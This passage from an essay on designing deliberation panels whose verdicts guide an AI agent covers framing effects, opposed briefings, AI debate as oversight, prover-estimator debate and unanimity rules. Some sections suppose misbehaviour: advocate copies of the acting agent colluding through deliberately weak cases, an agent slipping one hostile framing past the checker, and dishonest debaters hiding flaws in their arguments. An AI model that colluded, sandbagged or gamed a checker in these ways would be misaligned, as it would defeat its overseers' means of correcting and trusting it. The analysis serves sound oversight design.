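A more ambitious rule is based on how the persuasion works. Joe Carlsmith, who credits a discussion with Carl Shulman, suggests that a method of persuasion should count for less if it would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker can convince someone of anything, convincing that person of C is little evidence for C.

To apply this to the land question, the auditor asks the author to write the best case for C to a panel that prefers A, and the best case for A to a panel that prefers C. If both texts usually reverse the panel's preference, the auditor rejects the author's reversals. This rule would by definition exclude the unlimited persuader, and nobody would need to find the trick in the text.

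Kim and Flanigan's experiment comes close to a direct test. They told models that experts or a majority favoured a certain answer, without giving a reason, and collected 972,000 responses. On factual questions, strong nudges towards the correct answer changed 40% of wrong answers, while nudges away from it changed 32% of right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. These results show that endorsements could move the models in either direction, but they are weaker evidence that the models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. Before any nudge, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so it would be surprising if they could recognize pressure towards those answers as good.

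The rule can also reject good arguments because its result depends on the persuader's skill as well as the text. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12.1 points when it argued against them and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for them, and the two effects were statistically indistinguishable in size. A strict auditor would reject both sets of arguments, even though those against the theories were usually right. The auditor would also reject the arguments of a good philosophy teacher who can persuade students of either side of a debate. Requiring the persuader to be truthful first makes the comparison fairer. With that requirement, the same type of model lowered belief in the theories by 11 points and raised it by less than 5.

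The rule doesn't exclude persuasion whose effect depends on its content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Some would call it brainwashing and others a more compelling vision of life, and anyone who had read it would take the second view. The rule allows the novel because its author couldn't necessarily write an equally effective one in favour of altruism.

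Something similar could happen with the land. A story about the last animal of a species might move nearly every reader towards C, while no story about ten billion people each gaining eighty years has the same effect. This difference would look like evidence that C has the better case, but it may only show that people respond more strongly to one dying animal than to a very large number.

Carlsmith notes that the rule is also too broad because people become attached to their home towns and families partly through processes that would have attached them to different ones. The rule's usual justification is weaker here too. On a factual question, we distrust a speaker who can convince us of anything because being convinced by them isn't a reliable sign of the truth. But if the deliberation itself defines what is valuable, there is no independent truth that we could be persuaded to get wrong.

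### Random draws and searches compared

Having an author search for framings can take far fewer deliberations than searching at random. An author who tries fifty texts, with ten runs of each, uses 500 deliberations. Thirty fresh runs of the most successful text and thirty of the original bring the total to 560, compared with 90,000 for the earlier random search for a one-in-1,000 framing. The saving shrinks if the author first practises on a private copy of the panel, and the auditor also has to pay for the author and the checker.

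| | Random draws | Rewarded author |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberations in these examples | 90,000 | 560 |
| What reversals show | How common they are in the pool | That at least one admissible text causes one |
| What no reversal shows | An upper limit on their share of the pool | That this author failed within this budget |
| Hardest thing to agree on | The framings and their weights | The author's strength and what is admissible |

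An author can also discover texts that nobody thought to put in the pool. But the auditor can't infer from finding one how often an ordinary framing would reverse the verdict. It makes sense to draw from the pool at random first, because if ordinary rewording changes the verdict, that is enough to discredit it without a search by a skilled opponent.

If an interested party will write the text for the real deliberation, the auditor only needs an author as persuasive as that party to write the test versions. The designer can therefore make the test easier by not letting the strongest persuaders work on the framing or the briefing. This matters most when the strongest persuader is the agent that will act on the verdict, because the auditor may have no equally persuasive author to use in the test.

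## Letting opposing parties write the briefings

Even an author who writes only true sentences chooses which facts the panel reads and which come first. The designer can limit this power by dividing the briefing among several authors who want different verdicts, so that each has a reason to supply what the others leave out. The panel then deliberates once, whereas testing a verdict under randomly drawn framings can take thousands of deliberations.

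For the land question, the designer recruits one advocate for A (more people), one for B (longer lives) and one for C (preserved nature). Each writes an opening statement of the same length without seeing the others. They then exchange statements, and each writes a short rebuttal to the other two. Any advocate can challenge a factual claim, and its author must then produce a source, correct the claim or withdraw it. If they still disagree, the briefing lists the claim as disputed. The advocates also have to agree on the wording of the question, because calling the additional people "newcomers" there would undo much of the benefit of a balanced briefing. If they can't agree, each writes a framing and the panel reads all three.

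One statement still has to come first, and models may favour whatever they read last, as Tennant and colleagues found. The designer can balance this within a single deliberation by giving panellists the same documents in different orders. With three parties, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each party first, second and last once. But B then directly follows A twice, while A never directly follows B. With twelve panellists, the designer can avoid this by giving each of the six possible orders to two panellists.

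### Why rivals might expose an omission

A relevant fact stays out of the briefing only if no party both wants it there and finds it. Suppose that *k* parties would gain from a fact, and that each independently has a chance *s* of finding it. The chance that the briefing omits it is

(1 − s)^k

The table shows what happens to three invented facts if *s* is 80%.

| Fact | Advocates who gain from it | Chance of omission |
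|---|---|---|
| Many species live only on this land | C | 20% |
| People would spend most of their extra years in poor health | A and C | 4% |
| Dividing the land would achieve most of what each side wants | None | 100% |

If every option has an advocate, any fact that changes which option should win will help at least one advocate. The third fact stays hidden because it supports an option that nobody listed.

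The argument therefore holds only if the parties are really opposed, are about equally able, and together cover every live option. If C's advocate has only a 30% chance of finding the fact about the species, the chance of omission rises from 20% to 70%. If A's advocate secretly wants B to win, only C's advocate has a reason to report the poor health. The argument also requires independent searches. Three advocates who rely on the same language model may overlook the same facts, and the chance of missing the second fact could then be close to 20% instead of 4%.

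Rivalry also gives each advocate a reason to exaggerate. The others can object, but the panel then has to decide whom to believe.

### Deliberative Polls and the Oregon reviews

Organisers of public deliberations have long needed briefings that opposing sides will accept. In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin describe a Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they deliberate. The participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups with trained moderators, and attend sessions with competing experts and politicians. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers publish the briefings, so outsiders can look for omissions.

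America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll of American voters, covered immigration, the economy, healthcare, foreign policy and the environment. Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, reports that policy experts from both parties prepared and vetted the briefing booklet with an advisory committee. A single shared text keeps the briefing readable, but it also lets the two sides bargain over what goes in. They might agree to leave out a proposal that embarrasses them both, whereas a third party with its own pages could include it.

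There is little evidence of how such briefings affect participants, apart from their own ratings. At one Deliberative Poll, described by the European Policy Institute, between 69% and 75% of participants gave each part of the event, including the briefing materials, at least 8 out of 10 for helping them clarify their positions. Organisers at Stanford also report very high ratings for their briefings and experts. These ratings can't account for omitted facts that participants have never heard of.

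The slides for *How Polarized is America . . . Really?* list 523 participants in America in One Room and 844 people in a control group. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of the briefing, the discussions and the experts. To find out what including opposing sides in the briefing contributed, the organisers would have had to give another group of participants a one-sided briefing.

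Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gives the opposing parties a more direct role. A panel of randomly selected voters studies a proposed law before the whole state votes on it. A document from the Oregon Legislature describes panels of 20 to 25 people who meet for four days and question independent experts as well as advocates for and against the measure. The organisers choose the advocates and draw up a list of possible witnesses with them, and the panellists then decide which witnesses to call. The panel may therefore uncover a fact that neither side wants to mention, but only if a panellist thinks to ask about it.

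*Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections (2016)* describes two panels of 24 people that reviewed a tax measure and a proposal for private casinos in 2012. Each panel wrote a one-page statement for other voters. Researchers who evaluated one review reported in Communication Currents that the deliberation was good, partly because the panellists controlled the witnesses and the final statement. They also found that the advocates were not always prepared for sustained deliberation and were "oriented toward winning".

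That orientation makes an advocate look for an opponent's omissions, but it doesn't necessarily produce a helpful text. Democracy Fund, an American foundation, describes an online experiment in which Oregon voters took a ten-question test on one ballot measure. Those who had read the citizens' statement learned more than those who had read the official explanation or a similar amount of paid arguments for and against the measure.

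The paid arguments are the closest of the three to what opposing advocates would give a simulated panel. The result suggests that a designer might do better to have one panel question the advocates and write a summary for a second panel, which gives the verdict. But the first panel would then control the briefing. The test also measured knowledge of a law, which is easier to score than a judgment about what matters.

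### When competing framings cancel out

In Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, people undid a framing effect by talking to others who had read a different article. Presenting people with competing framings can have a similar effect. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people about government spending on the poor and about a rally by an extremist group. Some heard a framing that favoured one side, some heard one that favoured the other, and some heard both.

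People who heard one framing tended to move towards it. Those who heard both were more likely to take the side that matched their values. For example, people who cared most about free speech tended to support the rally, and people who cared most about public order tended to oppose it.

This is encouraging for a designer who wants the verdict to depend on the panel's values rather than the briefing author's emphasis. It also makes the choice of panel more important. If two strong framings cancel out, the panel may end up close to where its members started, so a designer who knows their values could predict the verdict.

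The framings in that study were about equally persuasive. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested what happens when some framings are stronger than others. One of their two issues was a proposal to limit urban growth, which resembles the land question. They first had people rate how persuasive various arguments were. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the limits, and the economic cost was a strong argument against them. They then gave participants different combinations of these and weaker arguments from each side.

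The effects of two strong opposing arguments largely cancelled out, but a strong argument usually outweighed a weak one. Repeating the weak argument did little to help it, and sometimes it pushed better-informed people further towards the other side. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it.

A weak advocate can leave a side worse off than having no advocate. If A's advocate argues that ten billion additional people would make better use of the land's football pitches, some panellists may conclude that nobody has a good reason to want A. Giving both sides equal space wouldn't help, because the argument itself is weak.

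The stronger argument should win if its strength comes from giving a better reason. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking people what they found persuasive, and a story about a dying animal could score highly without giving a better reason.

### Debate between AI systems

AI researchers study a similar arrangement called debate. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than the people judging them. Two systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, similar to having a single author write the briefing.

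*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported an early success. Debaters answered questions about a story that the judge couldn't see, and quoted passages to support their answers. Debate raised accuracy from 48% unaided to 76% for language-model judges, and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

Later experiments gave more mixed results when the judge could see all the evidence. Some of the early gain probably came from the debaters finding the right passage, and it's unclear how much of that gain would carry over to the land panel. A short proxy simulation starts with little information about the land, so it may benefit from advocates who find the relevant facts, but an idealized panel with enormous resources could look them up itself.

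In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no privileged text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments in three short turns each. They wrote at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

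Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Language models benefited less consistently as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. An auditor who tests opposed briefings on a panel of models may therefore underestimate how much the briefings would help people.

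Putting the judges in a group didn't always help either. In panels of similar judges, minority members with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels, which is a reason not to build the land panel from twelve copies of one model.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a model judge another model's work. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting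 wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judges tended to summarize the critic's objection as testimony rather than check it.

The critics in that experiment could also agree with the solution, so the judge could learn from whether they disagreed. C's advocate will object to A whatever its merits, so the panel can learn only from the content of the objection. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Leaving them out here would shorten the process, but the judges in that experiment could check the code or the puzzle themselves. A panel that can't verify a claim about beetles may need A's advocate to explain what is wrong with it.

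These experiments all measured accuracy against a known answer, and the land question has none. When a debate is about a story or a program, more accurate verdicts are evidence that the debate works, and designers can use that evidence to improve the procedure. When it is about a question of value, designers can measure only persuasion, agreement and stability.

The designer can at least check whether having opposing parties write the briefing removes the writers' influence on the verdict. The designer recruits two advocates for each of the three sides, and all of them work separately. Taking one advocate from each side gives eight teams, and so eight briefings. Thirty runs on each briefing make 240 deliberations. If the panel ranks A first under some teams and C first under others, the verdict still depends on who writes the briefing, even though every briefing presents all three sides.

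### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An advocate can make a false claim hard to refute by splitting it into many smaller claims. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it emerged in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but has no practical way to find out which.

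Something similar could happen in a dispute over the land. Suppose A's advocate says that development would wipe out no species and divides this into ten claims, one for each region. C's advocate has good evidence that exactly one species would die out, because exactly one did in every similar project, but can't tell where it lives. If the rules require C's advocate to pick one region to contest, the chance of picking the right one is one in ten. If A's advocate then divides the chosen region into ten districts, the chance of finding the right district falls to one in a hundred. When C's advocate chooses wrongly, the panel sees them challenge a true claim and may conclude that the other claims are true as well.

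In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A's advocate, as the prover, still divides the argument into smaller claims, and C's advocate, as the estimator, assigns each a probability. C's advocate can say that each region has a 10% chance of containing the doomed species and that exactly one does. A's advocate must then choose a region for further debate and say whether its probability is too high or too low.

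If A's advocate doesn't know where the species lives either, they will probably choose a region without it, where the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If they divide that region into ten districts and still can't find a flaw, the next error is about one point. The protocol rewards the prover in proportion to the errors they identify, so obfuscation earns very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with computation comparable to the prover's.

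The protocol has a cost for honest provers because some correct arguments depend on every small claim being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρε

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of studies support a drug. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and this gives ρ = 4. An argument that no species will die out in any of ten regions has ρ = 10, because a 1% chance of error in each region can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is false.

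An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of times the protocol divides the argument. With two divisions, it is 1/64 for the argument about the drug and 1/1,000 for the one about the land. The smaller the reward, the more precisely the estimator must work to keep a dishonest prover from earning just as much. If the only available arguments are too fragile, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. (A revision of July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.)

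The last round compares the estimator's probability with a human judgment on a question small enough to answer directly. "Does this beetle live anywhere else?" could be such a question, so the protocol may help advocates settle factual disputes in a briefing. A question of value such as "Is losing this beetle worse than one person never existing?" is just as short, but people's answers may depend on its wording. Dividing the land question into such questions could create thousands of new framings to test.

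### Choosing the parties

Most failures of opposed briefings begin with the choice of advocates. On the land question, the ten billion people who would benefit from B are alive and can hire an advocate, read the draft and complain about it. The people A would create don't exist, and the species C would protect can't understand a briefing. Someone else has to appoint advocates for them, and none of them can object if those advocates do a poor job. If the designer only invites interested parties to come forward, A may have no advocate. The panel would then compare longer lives with preserved nature, and no one would report facts that help only A.

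Parties who disagree about the verdict can still share an interest. A and B both require developing the land, so their advocates both gain if the panel believes it is barren. If each party gets equal space, two thirds of the briefing comes from people who want development. The designer could give C half the space, but A's advocate would object that A and B are different proposals and that each deserves as much space as C.

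Supporters of A could also split into two parties, one that wants the additional people to live in cities and another that wants them to live in villages, and so get two of the four statements. This resembles adding near-copies of a framing to the pool, and grouping similar parties leads to the same disputes over which ones belong together.

The worst shared interest would be one the advocates also share with the agent that will act on the verdict. Suppose the advocates for A, B and C are all copies of that agent, and C is the easiest verdict for it to satisfy. The advocates for A and B could write competent but unpersuasive cases, along with rebuttals that make the contest look real.

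If the parties are sincere but differ in skill, the designer can measure the difference by making them swap sides. Suppose that 70% of panellists prefer A to C when writer X argues for A and writer Y argues for C, but only 40% do after the writers swap. If X's greater skill adds the same number of points to whichever option X defends, the average of 55% estimates support for A with equally able advocates, and X's advantage is worth 15 points.

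The swap doesn't correct for a bias that both writers share. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive (2025)* reports that models are more persuasive when they defend positions they already hold, although arguing the opposite side can produce higher-quality arguments. If X and Y both favour A, each may argue for it more persuasively than for C. The average would then count their shared preference as a strength of A. Human advocates often refuse to argue for a side they oppose, so the test mainly suits AI-written briefings.

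Treating a three-sided dispute as two-sided can change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose twelve panellists have these rankings:

| Panellists | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | C | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |

If the panel chooses among the three options by first preferences, C wins with five votes. But if an organiser frames the dispute as a choice between development and preservation, development wins by seven votes to five. When the panel then decides how to develop the land, B beats A by eight votes to four. B wins because of how the organiser divided the dispute, even though it had the fewest first preferences.

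The person who chooses the parties therefore has much of the power that the single author had. With five possible advocates for each side, they can pick from 125 teams, much as the designer in the earlier example could pick from sixty draft framings. They can also appoint a weak advocate for A, whose arguments may hurt A's case more than having no advocate would.

Letting each side choose its own advocate would help, but only for sides whose members can choose. For the other sides, the designer could draw advocates by lottery from a list of qualified people. Anyone who thought a live option was missing could apply to represent it, and the panel could call its own witnesses, as in Oregon. Someone would still have to decide who is qualified and which options are live.

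Oregon also gives the moderators who ran the panels some responsibility for the rules. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Evaluation of citizen panel procedures* (2021), they meet after an election to evaluate the procedures and appoint two moderators to the commission that oversees the reviews. They have seen where an advocate was unprepared or a side went unheard, but they can hardly report on a party that nobody invited.

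### Time, recruitment and length

Opposed briefings need less computing than repeated deliberations but more people. A four-day Oregon review with 24 panellists takes 96 paid person-days per measure, not counting moderators, advocates and experts. Oregon pays panellists roughly the average daily wage and covers transport and childcare. The Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, notes that each Oregon review relies on private funding. This gives funders some influence over which disputes get reviewed.

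Simulated panellists don't need wages, but the advocates still need time to research, exchange drafts and settle factual disputes. A party that benefits from delay can cause it by challenging every sentence. On the land question, C benefits because the land stays as it is until someone decides otherwise. The designer can limit the number of challenges, but an advocate could then make more false claims than the others can contest.

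The briefing grows quickly with the number of parties. If each of *k* parties writes an opening of *w* words and a rebuttal of *v* words to every other party, the total length is

kw + k(k − 1)v

If each party writes a 10,000-word opening and a 2,000-word rebuttal to every other party, two parties produce 24,000 words and three produce 42,000. Six parties, one for each possible ranking of A, B and C, produce 120,000. An idealized panel has time to read all of it. A proxy panel may give too much weight to the last part or lose track of the first, so someone may have to write it a summary. The writer of that summary would again control the order of the material and what gets left out.

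## Treating a verdict that changes with framing as undefined

Even with opposed briefings, someone must choose the parties and the order of the material, and either choice can change the verdict. A designer can accept this and rely only on judgments that stay the same under every framing, treating all other comparisons as undefined.

Under this unanimity rule, x is definitely better than y only if no admissible framing, meaning none in the framing pool F, leads the panel to put y above x. If the panel never ties two options and never refuses to answer, that is the same as requiring every framing to put x above y:

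x ≻ y if and only if V(q, f, b, r) ranks x above y for every f in F

If ties are possible, the designer also has to require that at least one framing puts x above y. Otherwise, two options that always tied would each count as definitely better than the other. Because the random run r can also change a ranking, "the ranking under f" means the ranking the panel returns most often over many runs.

Applied to f1 and f2, the rule keeps only the judgment that longer lives (B) are better than preserved nature (C).

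### Choices that never conflict

The rule's closest formal precedent is in economics. Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, which is difficult when a change of framing changes the choice. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, working paper 2008, journal article 2009) proposes keeping only the choices that never conflict. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if they never choose y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel respect choices for their own sake, without claiming that they reveal true preferences, and accept whatever ambiguity remains.

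Bernheim and Rangel also suggest a way to tell a framing from a feature of the options, which is to suppose that a planner makes the choice for the person. A red car is still red when the planner chooses it, so its colour is a feature of the option. The order in which the person would have read the list belongs to their act of choosing, so it is part of the framing. By this test, the extinction of a species is a feature of options A and B, while the word "newcomers" is part of the framing. They accept that analysts may draw the line differently in less clear cases.

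P* can't contain a cycle. Suppose that a panel unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and then had to choose one of the three. It couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. That leaves it nothing to choose, so the cycle is impossible.

This argument only works if we know what the panel would choose from the full list. Suppose a panel picks A from A and B, B from B and C, C from A and C, and A from all three. It unambiguously chooses A over B and B over C, but the ranking of A and C is undefined because C wins when only those two are offered and A wins when all three are. An auditor who asked only about pairs would have recorded a cycle. The simplest remedy is to get a complete ranking under every framing and derive all choices from that ranking, in which case P* and the unanimity rule are the same.

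Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that makes more comparisons than P* must sometimes overrule a choice. A designer who wants more definite judgments therefore has to declare some option inferior even though the panel would choose it under an admissible framing.

### When the surviving comparisons hide a preference

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar model. They define a frame as observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their relation ranks x above y if the person chooses x over y in every frame when those are the only two options. Because the relation uses only choices between two options, it needs extra conditions to rule out cycles.

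Such a relation can lose a lot of information, as their examples show. Suppose someone multiplies each option's weight by the number of advertisements they have seen for it, then chooses the option with the highest result. If A has a weight of 5 and C a weight of 1, A wins when each has one advertisement, but C wins when it has six and A still has one. If the frames include every possible number of advertisements, either option can win, so the comparison is undefined even though the person gives A five times the weight. Similarly, a framing pool that allows unlimited repetition could make every verdict on the land undefined.

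Another chooser considers only the most noticeable options and picks the best of those. The frame determines how many options the chooser considers. Option x beats option y in every frame only if x is both better and more noticeable, so an excellent but obscure option can never beat an obvious one in every frame.

A third chooser goes down a list and takes the first satisfactory option. Their choice depends on the order of the list, which makes them look indifferent between the satisfactory options. But they may still value some of these more than others, and would want whoever writes the list to put those first. An undefined verdict is therefore not evidence that the panel considers the options equally good.

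Both models assume the frame comes from outside the decision. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, contrast them with a model in which frames arise within the decision. That model seems closer to a long deliberation, because a panel with centuries to think will invent its own descriptions of the land, and the designer controls only the framing the panel starts with.

### Truth on every way of being precise

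Some philosophers apply a similar test to vague words. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, so many cut-offs would be reasonable. According to supervaluationism, a vague claim is true only if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, and false only if it is false on all of them. A man with no hair is bald on any cut-off. A man with thinning hair may be bald on some reasonable cut-offs but not others, in which case "He is bald" is neither true nor false.

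A compound claim can be true even if neither of its parts is. Wherever we put the cut-off, the man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, so "He is bald or he isn't" is true. Likewise, one option for the land comes first under f1 and a different one under f2, so "One of these options is best" is true under every framing, although no option is definitely best. An agent that accepted this claim might waste a lot of effort looking for the best option.

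The comparison with vague words has a weakness. Each admissible cut-off for "bald" is a reasonable reading of the word, but a framing may merely influence the panel's verdict. Someone who ranks C first because it was at the top of the list hasn't found a more precise meaning of "better". The unanimity rule treats a reversal caused by list order the same as one between two thoughtful views about what makes an outcome better.

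### What unanimity guarantees and what it costs

If each framing yields a consistent ranking, the definite judgments contain no cycles, and anything that follows logically from them is also definite. For example, if A beats B and B beats C under every framing, then A beats C under every framing. The same holds for other kinds of claims, so an agent can combine any number of definite judgments without reaching a conclusion that is false under some framing.

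However, a panel can be inconsistent under a single framing. Suppose that four panellists rank the options A-B-C, four rank them B-C-A and four rank them C-A-B, and the panel decides each pair by majority vote. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by eight votes to four. If this happens under every framing, the rule accepts the cycle because the verdicts don't change. The designer has to prevent such cycles through the voting method, for instance by making the panel vote on complete rankings.

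The main drawback of requiring unanimity is that adding a framing to the pool can remove definite judgments but never create one, so a designer who tests more thoroughly tends to get fewer answers.

Under the unanimity rule, a single hostile framing cancels any verdict. If one framing in 1,000 is hostile, 3,000 random draws would probably include one. Grouping similar framings into families doesn't help, because the rule ignores how common a framing is. An agent that would benefit from an undefined verdict only needs to get one framing past the checker. Bernheim and Rangel themselves accept that counting every conceivable choice situation could produce conflicts that make choices almost useless as a guide.

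The rule costs less when framing changes the panel's judgments only slightly. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, an irrelevant number that someone has just seen affects how much they value one good relative to another. We can apply this to the land. Suppose the panel counts one year of life for an additional person as equal to *d* years for an existing person, and that framing moves *d* between 0.8 and 1.1. Option B gives ten billion existing people eighty more years each. If option A creates *N* billion people who live for eighty years, A is better under a given framing when

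dN > 10

| People created under A | Comparison of A with B |
|---|---|
| More than 12.5 billion | A is definitely better |
| 9.1 to 12.5 billion | Undefined |
| Fewer than 9.1 billion | B is definitely better |

The original ten billion people fall in the undefined range. If framing moved *d* only between 0.99 and 1.01, that range would shrink to between 9.9 and 10.1 billion people. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that as a person's choices approach those of a perfectly consistent chooser, P* approaches that chooser's preferences. The rule is therefore most useful when framing has little effect on choices.

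### Discarding suspect framings

Each extra framing can only remove comparisons, so discarding framings can only restore them. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood which options they had. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors are ambivalent about being run over, and their choices when they notice the traffic are a better guide to what they want.

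Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience to show that someone misunderstood a choice, but a simple knowledge test may be enough. After the panel gives its verdict on the land, the auditor could ask how long the additional people would live and whether the species exist anywhere else. If panellists reliably answer incorrectly under one framing, the auditor has a good reason to discard the verdict given under that framing. When the evidence is less clear, Bernheim and Rangel suggest calling the choice provisionally suspect and reporting the results with and without it.

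This works well for confusing texts but does little about emphasis. A panel could answer every factual question correctly under both f1 and f2 and still rank A first under one and last under the other. To discard f2, someone would have to judge that "newcomers" distorts the question, and supporters of B might disagree. Discarding f2 would also make the whole ranking A-B-C definite, so whoever decides which framings to discard could gain the influence that the author of a single framing had. The auditor can limit that influence by writing the knowledge test in advance and having people who haven't seen the verdicts apply it.

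A panel can't settle a conflict between its own choices by deciding which one to trust. Bernheim and Rangel argue that this decision is just one more choice, made in one more situation. It settles the conflict only if the designer also throws out the choice the panel rejected, and that requires a prior judgment that choices about choices have more authority than other choices.

### Counting the people whom framing doesn't move

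Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, keep all the framings and look for people whose choices don't depend on them. In their introductory example, 40% of customers let a company use their personal data if they have to opt in, and 65% do if they have to opt out. Suppose that making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it. Then the 40% who opted in would also share their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opted out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. These two groups make up 75% of customers, and about 53% of them (40/75) want to share their data.

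This calculation assumes that something like a lottery decides which policy each customer faces, that the policy doesn't change what customers really want, and that customers who would choose the same thing under both policies actually prefer it. It also assumes that the default never pushes anyone the opposite way. Under these assumptions, the proportion of all customers who prefer to share their data lies between 40% and 65%, but without the last one it could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

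To narrow the range, a researcher has to learn something about the other 25%. The researcher could assume these people want the same things as consistent people of similar age and education. Another option is to change how carefully people choose, for example by putting some under time pressure, and study those who become inconsistent as a result. Ignoring inconsistent people would be risky. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees whose enrolment depended more on the default were also more likely to prefer being enrolled, so counting only the consistent employees would understate support for the plan.

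Averaging over framings has a different problem, which Goldin and Reck illustrate with a referendum. Suppose 60% of voters would vote the same way under either of two wordings, and 80% of those support the proposal. The other 40% vote for whichever side the wording on their ballot favours. If half the ballots use a wording that favours the proposal and half use one that favours rejecting it, support averages 68%. A proposal that needs 75% would fail, although 80% of the voters with a stable view support it.

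With simulated people, a designer can start two copies of the same panellist from the same state, show them different framings, and see whether they agree. The designer then doesn't have to assume that a framing pushes everyone in the same direction. But comparing the copies doesn't show what an inconsistent panellist wants, and trying to find out presupposes that the panellist has a preference. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preference can stop after counting the consistent ones.

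### Accepting verdicts that hold under most framings

A softer rule accepts a judgment if it holds under a large enough share of framings, say 60% or 90%, so one hostile framing in 1,000 would make no difference. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a version of this rule, which they call the preponderance criterion, and raise two objections. The first is that anyone can invent more variations of a situation, so there is no obvious way to count how common one is. The second is that a rare framing may be the one people understand best. Perhaps 99 of 100 briefings give the age of the species as a number, and only one has a timeline that makes panellists grasp how long 800,000 years is. Most framings might then produce the same verdict because they share the same defect.

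The threshold rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose that three equal blocks of framings lead the panel to three different rankings:

| Judgment | Framings that give A-B-C | Framings that give B-C-A | Framings that give C-A-B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| B is better than C | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| C is better than A | No | Yes | Yes | 67% |

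At a threshold of 60%, all three judgments pass and form a cycle, although each framing gives a consistent ranking. An agent that followed them could forever replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, and count each step as an improvement.

With *m* options, only a threshold above (m − 1)/m rules out such cycles. Suppose every judgment in a cycle holds in more than (m − 1)/m of the framings. Each then fails in less than 1/m of them. A cycle has at most *m* judgments, so even if no two fail in the same framing, at least one framing must support them all. That is impossible if each framing gives a consistent ranking. The threshold has to be above two-thirds with three options, 90% with ten, and 99% with 100.

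Claims that don't rank options can conflict in the same way. Suppose the land has ten regions, and each tenth of the framings leads the panel to protect a different region and develop the other nine. "Region 1 should be developed" holds under 90% of framings, and so does the same claim about every other region. At a threshold of 90%, all ten claims pass, and an agent that accepted them would develop all the land, which no framing supports. The claim that at least one region should stay wild also passes, because it holds under every framing, and it contradicts the other ten taken together.

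To guarantee that at least one framing supports all the accepted claims, the threshold has to be above 90% for ten claims and above 99.9% for 1,000. An agent with wide responsibilities would probably rely on far more than 1,000 judgments, so its designer would have to require almost unanimous agreement among framings.

The designer can instead apply the threshold to complete rankings or plans. If more than half of the framings must return exactly the same ranking, at most one ranking can pass, and it won't contradict itself. But in both examples above, no ranking or plan would pass. Exact agreement also becomes less likely as the number of options grows, since six options already allow 720 rankings. A small disagreement about fourth and fifth place could keep the procedure from reporting that nearly every framing puts the same option last.

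### What variation shows about the panel's values

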